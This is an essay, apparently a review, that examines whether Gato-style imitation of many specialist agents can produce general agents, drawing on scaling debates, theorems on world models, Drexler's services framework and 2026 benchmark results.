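Some readers went further, including a commenter on LessWrong, a forum known for debates about AI risk, who called Gato a "sub-human-level AGI" in a discussion of the paper by Reed and colleagues. A separate post there argued that Gato's successors should do much better, because Gato was a hundredth the size of GPT-3, it had been kept small so that it could control a robot, and nobody had tuned its design very hard. The post relied heavily on Gato catching up with the expert at stacking unfamiliar blocks, though that expert set a modest standard.

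Sceptics in the discussion objected that Gato could not plan because it did not simulate the results of different actions. Others replied that nothing stops a transformer from learning to do this, and that a network with fixed weights can still learn from its input. One sceptic accepted that Gato would keep improving with scale, but thought most of the added intelligence would be in the new demonstrations, so they expected methods that experiment and plan to overtake it.

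The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered de Freitas in an essay, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He pointed to strange errors in Gato and similar systems. For example, the image generator DALL-E 2 could not reliably draw a red cube on top of a blue one. Marcus argued that success on some problems does not show that the same strategy will solve the rest, especially when the kinds of failure had not changed since 1988. He recommended learning from how people reason and represent concepts. He also quoted Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind researcher who doubted that Gato was evidence that scale alone is enough.

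Scott Alexander replied in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that for about ten years people had expected the gains from scale to stop, and the gains had continued. Neither argument from past experience is conclusive. But Marcus's other claim, that no AI was remotely close to reasoning about an arbitrary problem, has become hard to defend.

More than three and a half years later, in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus claimed vindication. His claim has some merit if "scale" means only larger networks and more data to imitate, because developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning. The claim is weaker if "scale" means everything on de Freitas's list.

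Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took a position between the two. In a post reproduced in Choe's *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (2022), he wrote that there is no such thing as AGI, since even humans are specialised, and that scaling is "necessary but not sufficient". According to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, LeCun thought machines would also have to learn how the world works by observing it, predict the effects of their actions, cope with uncertainty, and break complex tasks into smaller ones. Nobody could say how long this would take, because nobody knew how many new concepts it required.

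Sourbut's objection in *Gato's Generalisation* was more specific to Gato. Sourbut called the network "multi-purpose" and expected none of its generalisation to come from a general strategic or planning core. Prompting it with a finished task gives it a goal of sorts, but that goal must closely resemble those in its training data. Success on tasks well outside that data would have changed Sourbut's mind substantially. Sourbut expected big advances in general agents within the next two decades, but not from this approach.

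### Training on every task, or generalising to new ones

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways a system might come to do many tasks. Its developers can optimise it for each one, which he called the task-based approach, or it can work out new tasks with little or no training on them, which he called the generalisation-based approach. Gato's training is task-based, since it used recordings of an agent doing each of the control tasks, though its makers hoped that generalisation would follow.

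Ngo expected the task-based approach to work where data is plentiful, as in driving, but to struggle with a job like running a company, which combines many skills and gives feedback only after months or years. Nobody could record millions of episodes of such a job, so an AI would have to learn the relevant skills elsewhere and apply them to it.

Listing the tasks is another problem. In *Closer to AGI?*, Loukides (2022) asked whether a general intelligence would need thousands of tasks or millions, and whether anyone could list them all. Loukides pointed out that explaining a chess move takes only two abilities, chess and language, but they have to work together, and having 598 other abilities does not help.

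The number of tasks a network can handle depends heavily on whether it can combine features it has learned separately. For a rough calculation, suppose any task can be described by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it involves a gripper or a moving target. There are then 2²⁰, or about a million, possible tasks. If a network can handle only its training tasks and those that differ from one of them in a single feature, each training task covers 21 tasks, and Gato's 604 would cover at most 12,684, or 1.2 per cent. If the network instead learned each feature separately and could combine them freely, a few dozen well-chosen training tasks might be enough to cover the full million.

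Real tasks do not divide up so neatly, but the evidence on control is closer to the first case, since Gato, SIMA and NitroGen gained mostly from training on closely related tasks. Adding tasks one at a time therefore widens what such a network can do, but too slowly to cover every task. This route might still lead to general agents if larger networks get better at combining what they have learned, but none of the experiments on Gato tested that.

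### Whether the demonstrators set a ceiling

The best-known case against relying on imitation is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman ability in many important subjects. New theorems and inventions are by definition absent from existing human data, and most of the data good enough to improve a strong model has been used up or soon will be.

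Silver and Sutton illustrate the limits of imitation with a model trained to reason like the experts of its day. Five thousand years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and three hundred years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved on from each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world, which a model that only imitates them cannot do. Human raters impose a similar limit, because an agent gets no credit for a good idea that its rater doesn't appreciate. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards that come from measurable results, such as exam scores or the strength of a new material.

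Their main example is AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs based on human work, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with software that checks proofs.

The demonstrators' skill limits how well an imitator can perform, but it is not a strict limit. An imitator can sometimes beat its demonstrators, for example by averaging out their errors, even if it cannot discover a strategy that nobody has tried.

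The ceiling also applies differently to Gato than to a model of human text. Most of Gato's control specialists had already discovered what to do by trial and error before the shared network copied them. A developer could repeat the cycle by copying the specialists into one network, training new specialists from that network by reinforcement learning, and copying those. The data would then improve along with the agent, which would avoid Silver and Sutton's objection that a stronger agent will soon outgrow a fixed procedure for generating data.

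Silver and Sutton also give imitation an important role in their history of the field. Reinforcement learning produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but these methods did not extend from closed problems with a clear reward to open-ended ones. Systems that imitated human data gained that breadth but lost the ability to discover new knowledge. Silver and Sutton want to combine the breadth with the ability to discover.

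Silver has since started a company that drops imitation. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, one of its investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is building a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge from its own experience, with no pretraining. This is still a plan, but if it works, imitation will turn out to have been an optional shortcut to general agents.

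### Whether many goals force a model of the world

Supporters of this route can argue that, with enough tasks, learning how the world works becomes easier for a network than memorising each task. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to support this.

Zhu notes that people use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, for every combination of s, a and s′.

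The agents in the theorem receive a goal as well as observations. A goal may be a sequence of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out each probability P with an error of at most

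√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Say a robot's grasp succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but an observer doesn't know this. The observer lets the robot choose between raising its arm and then making ten grasps of which at most k succeed, or lowering its arm and then making ten grasps of which more than k succeed. The robot should pick whichever result is more likely. For k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35 per cent, so a good agent lowers its arm. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent, so it raises its arm. The observer can infer from the switch between 6 and 7 that the success rate is around 70 per cent.

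The guarantee is strongest for agents that can pursue long goals. If P is 0.5, a perfect agent with goals of depth 51 reveals it to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent needs a depth of 501 for the same precision. An agent's knowledge of rare events can still be inaccurate. If P is 0.001, the perfect agent with a depth of 51 could be off by 0.006, six times the true value. Richens and colleagues also proved that if all of an agent's goals concern the very next step, even perfect behaviour reveals nothing about these probabilities.

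The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of situations, fixed rules, and a way to get from any situation to any other. A house with a breakable vase fails the last condition because the break can't be undone. The agent must also see everything relevant and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both of these requirements on the agent. For agents that act partly at random, the new proof applies only if they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent.

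Competence at every goal is a harder condition to meet. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current situation alone will fall short of any required success rate, however low, on some sufficiently long goal. For instance, an agent that is 99 per cent as reliable as a perfect agent at each step would complete 500 steps in a row less than 1 per cent as often.

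Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. Their error bound is the sum of a term proportional to 1/n and a term for the agent's failures, so an agent may know a crucial step precisely while being wrong about much else. But their procedure checks its estimate against the true probability, which someone must already know.

The original theorem's conclusion also seems to hold reasonably well when its conditions aren't met. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world of 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but they could still recover the world's rules with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

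This supports Gato's approach less than it might appear to. The theorem shows that an agent that already achieves many goals must contain a model, but it does not show that training on many tasks will produce such an agent.

The goals must also belong to the same world. A robot that can carry out hundreds of plans in one kitchen must know how that kitchen behaves, because all the plans depend on the same facts. Gato's tasks are spread over hundreds of separate environments, often with a single goal in each, and knowing how the ball bounces in Pong doesn't help predict how blocks stack. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect shared knowledge across Gato's domains. It fits Meta-World better, where the same arm has about 50 goals, though each goal has its own objects.

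Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Schubert and colleagues' network, for example, could predict how unfamiliar bodies would move but needed an added planner to control them.

Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents must learn a world model, and take this as a reason to build explicit ones. Their theorem supports LeCun's claim that general agents need to predict the effects of their actions, but it doesn't establish how they should learn to do so. A network trained purely by imitation could acquire this knowledge implicitly, and the theorem would apply equally to it.

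### Many services instead of one agent

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that a general agent has to be a single network. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned this three years before Gato in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to picturing advanced AI as one mind pursuing its own aims, and proposed looking at how people produce AI systems and what those systems do. AI systems perform tasks, or services. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can automate that too. The result would be what Drexler called comprehensive AI services.

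In a talk that month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler summarised the central claim as "Automated service development is general intelligence". Agents would still exist, but as products for particular purposes. In an earlier version of the argument, recorded in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he says that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

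The complaint that Gato is no better than a collection of specialist networks would matter less if new specialists could be built automatically on request. A fixed collection is not general, because someone will eventually want a task it doesn't cover, but adding a specialist for each new task would make it general in practice, even if every network in it were narrow. Combining the specialists in one network would then be a matter of convenience.

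Speed is one difficulty. A real robot arm that makes 20 decisions a second would have to move continuously for about 116 days to practise for as many steps as one of Gato's Atari specialists did. The workshop would also need a way to score each new task, and for many jobs nobody has one. Running a company, Ngo's example, would be both slow to practise and hard to score.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo called Drexler's ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions. One can also object that a system able to build a specialist for any request has to understand the request, decide what data to collect, and notice when the new specialist has learned the wrong thing. This requires generalising to unfamiliar problems, so Drexler's proposal moves the need for general intelligence from the specialists to the system that builds them.

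Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, though language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated at all. Developments since then fit that model only partly. Companies do train specialists by a fairly routine process, as it suggests, but they then merge them into one model, and Drexler's model gives no particular reason for doing so.

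### What became of a larger Gato

In 2022, after DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company was scaling up Gato, forum users made forecasts about its successor. In *What will the scaled up GATO look like?*, one commenter gave a 75 per cent chance that it would have between 5 and 50 billion weights, while another expected 50 to 200 billion. The first commenter also gave a 70 per cent chance that training on other tasks would clearly help with most of the tasks studied, and a 90 per cent chance that the model would still be worse than people at Atari games it had not trained on.

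Elsewhere on the forum, someone asked what Gato could do if it were 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger, with data to match. One commenter was 95 per cent sure that nobody would build the version 100 times larger, and 99.9 per cent sure that nobody would build the largest, because the training data would be too hard to produce and developers would have to get data in some other way. If the largest version did exist, the commenter gave it a 50 per cent chance of being able to handle, or quickly learn, almost any problem on the timescale of its training tasks.

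DeepMind never published a second Gato. RoboCat, which used the same design a year later, was the same size. The robots' need for fast responses and the supply of recordings were tighter limits than the cost of computing, which a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the original paper estimated at only about $49,000 for Gato.

Networks of the largest size in that question now exist. A network a thousand times the size of Gato would have about 1.2 trillion weights, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, though it uses only a small part of them for each token. But it is a language model, and its developers got most of its breadth from text, so the commenter who expected a different source of data was right.

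A later comment in the forecasting thread guessed that the scaled-up Gato would turn out to be Gemini, Google's family of models for text and images. The guess was about half right. DeepMind did later fine-tune a Gemini model on gameplay to make SIMA 2, but Gemini itself was not simply Gato trained on a larger set of recordings of game-playing agents. SIMA 2 learned control after it already had a broad knowledge of the world, whereas Gato learned language and control together from random weights.

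The longer-range forecasts in that thread were surprisingly accurate. One commenter expected that within two years a Gato-like model would operate a computer through text commands and perhaps win a bronze medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof did better than bronze in 2024, but it was a specialist that had learned largely from its own attempts, not the kind of system the commenter had predicted.

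### General agents in December 2026

The best language models now meet the main test that The Next Web's critic set in 2022, which was learning to do new things without prior training on them. In March 2026, the best systems still scored below 1 per cent in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar worlds. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 70.3 per cent with the standard software and 100 per cent with test software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's verified results, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The surrounding software still matters a good deal, but even the lower score is far above the best scores in March.

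Paid work is a broader test. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These agents can take on a wide range of unfamiliar projects, but the best still falls short of a professional on more than half. All of the projects are digital, and robots are further behind.

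OpenAI and Anthropic publish few details of their training. The developers who do describe theirs use much the same method. They pretrain a large network to predict a huge amount of human text, then improve it by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Some, such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi, train several specialists at that stage and merge them.

Imitation plays a large part in the most general agents built so far. Text is recorded human behaviour, and a language model learns from it with the same penalty, −log p, that Gato used for button presses. Predicting recorded behaviour can therefore be the basis of a general agent. Anyone who ruled that out in 2022 was wrong, and de Freitas deserves some credit on this point.

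The people who wrote the text that language models learn from had broader abilities than specialist agents. They also recorded more than their actions. A recording of a Pong specialist contains its moves but no explanation of them, whereas people write down their goals, their reasons, their mistakes and how they fixed them. They explain how to do things they are not doing at the time, and they compare one task with another. Their writing therefore gives a network examples of how to work out a new problem, which no amount of expert Pong play provides. Algorithm Distillation showed something similar on a small scale. Its transformer learned to improve at new tasks only when its training recordings showed an agent improving.

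Text also mostly describes one world. Recipes, repair manuals and physics textbooks all depend on heat and gravity, so learning to predict one can help with the others. Text is therefore closer than Gato's separate games and simulators to the setting of Richens and colleagues' theorem, where many goals share the same facts. But the theorem is about agents that achieve goals, so it doesn't cover networks that predict text.

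The success of merged language models is also weak evidence for the plan behind Gato. The specialists being merged are general models with extra training, so merging starts with the breadth that Gato's training was meant to produce.

Today's models also differ from Gato in size, memory, reinforcement learning and the ability to reason at length before acting, so nobody can say how much of their success comes from the kind of behaviour they imitate. Researchers could isolate that effect by training two large transformers of the same size, with the same amount of computation, one on human text and the other only on recordings of narrow agents in thousands of environments. They would then give both the same reinforcement learning and test them in environments that neither had trained on.

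If the second network did about as well, copying narrow agents would be a viable alternative route to general agents. Existing evidence suggests the second network would do worse, because training on very different control tasks has rarely helped much. But that evidence comes from networks a hundred to a thousand times smaller than today's largest. The recordings needed for a fair test would be very expensive to make, and developers have had little reason to pay for them while human text gives them a better start for free.
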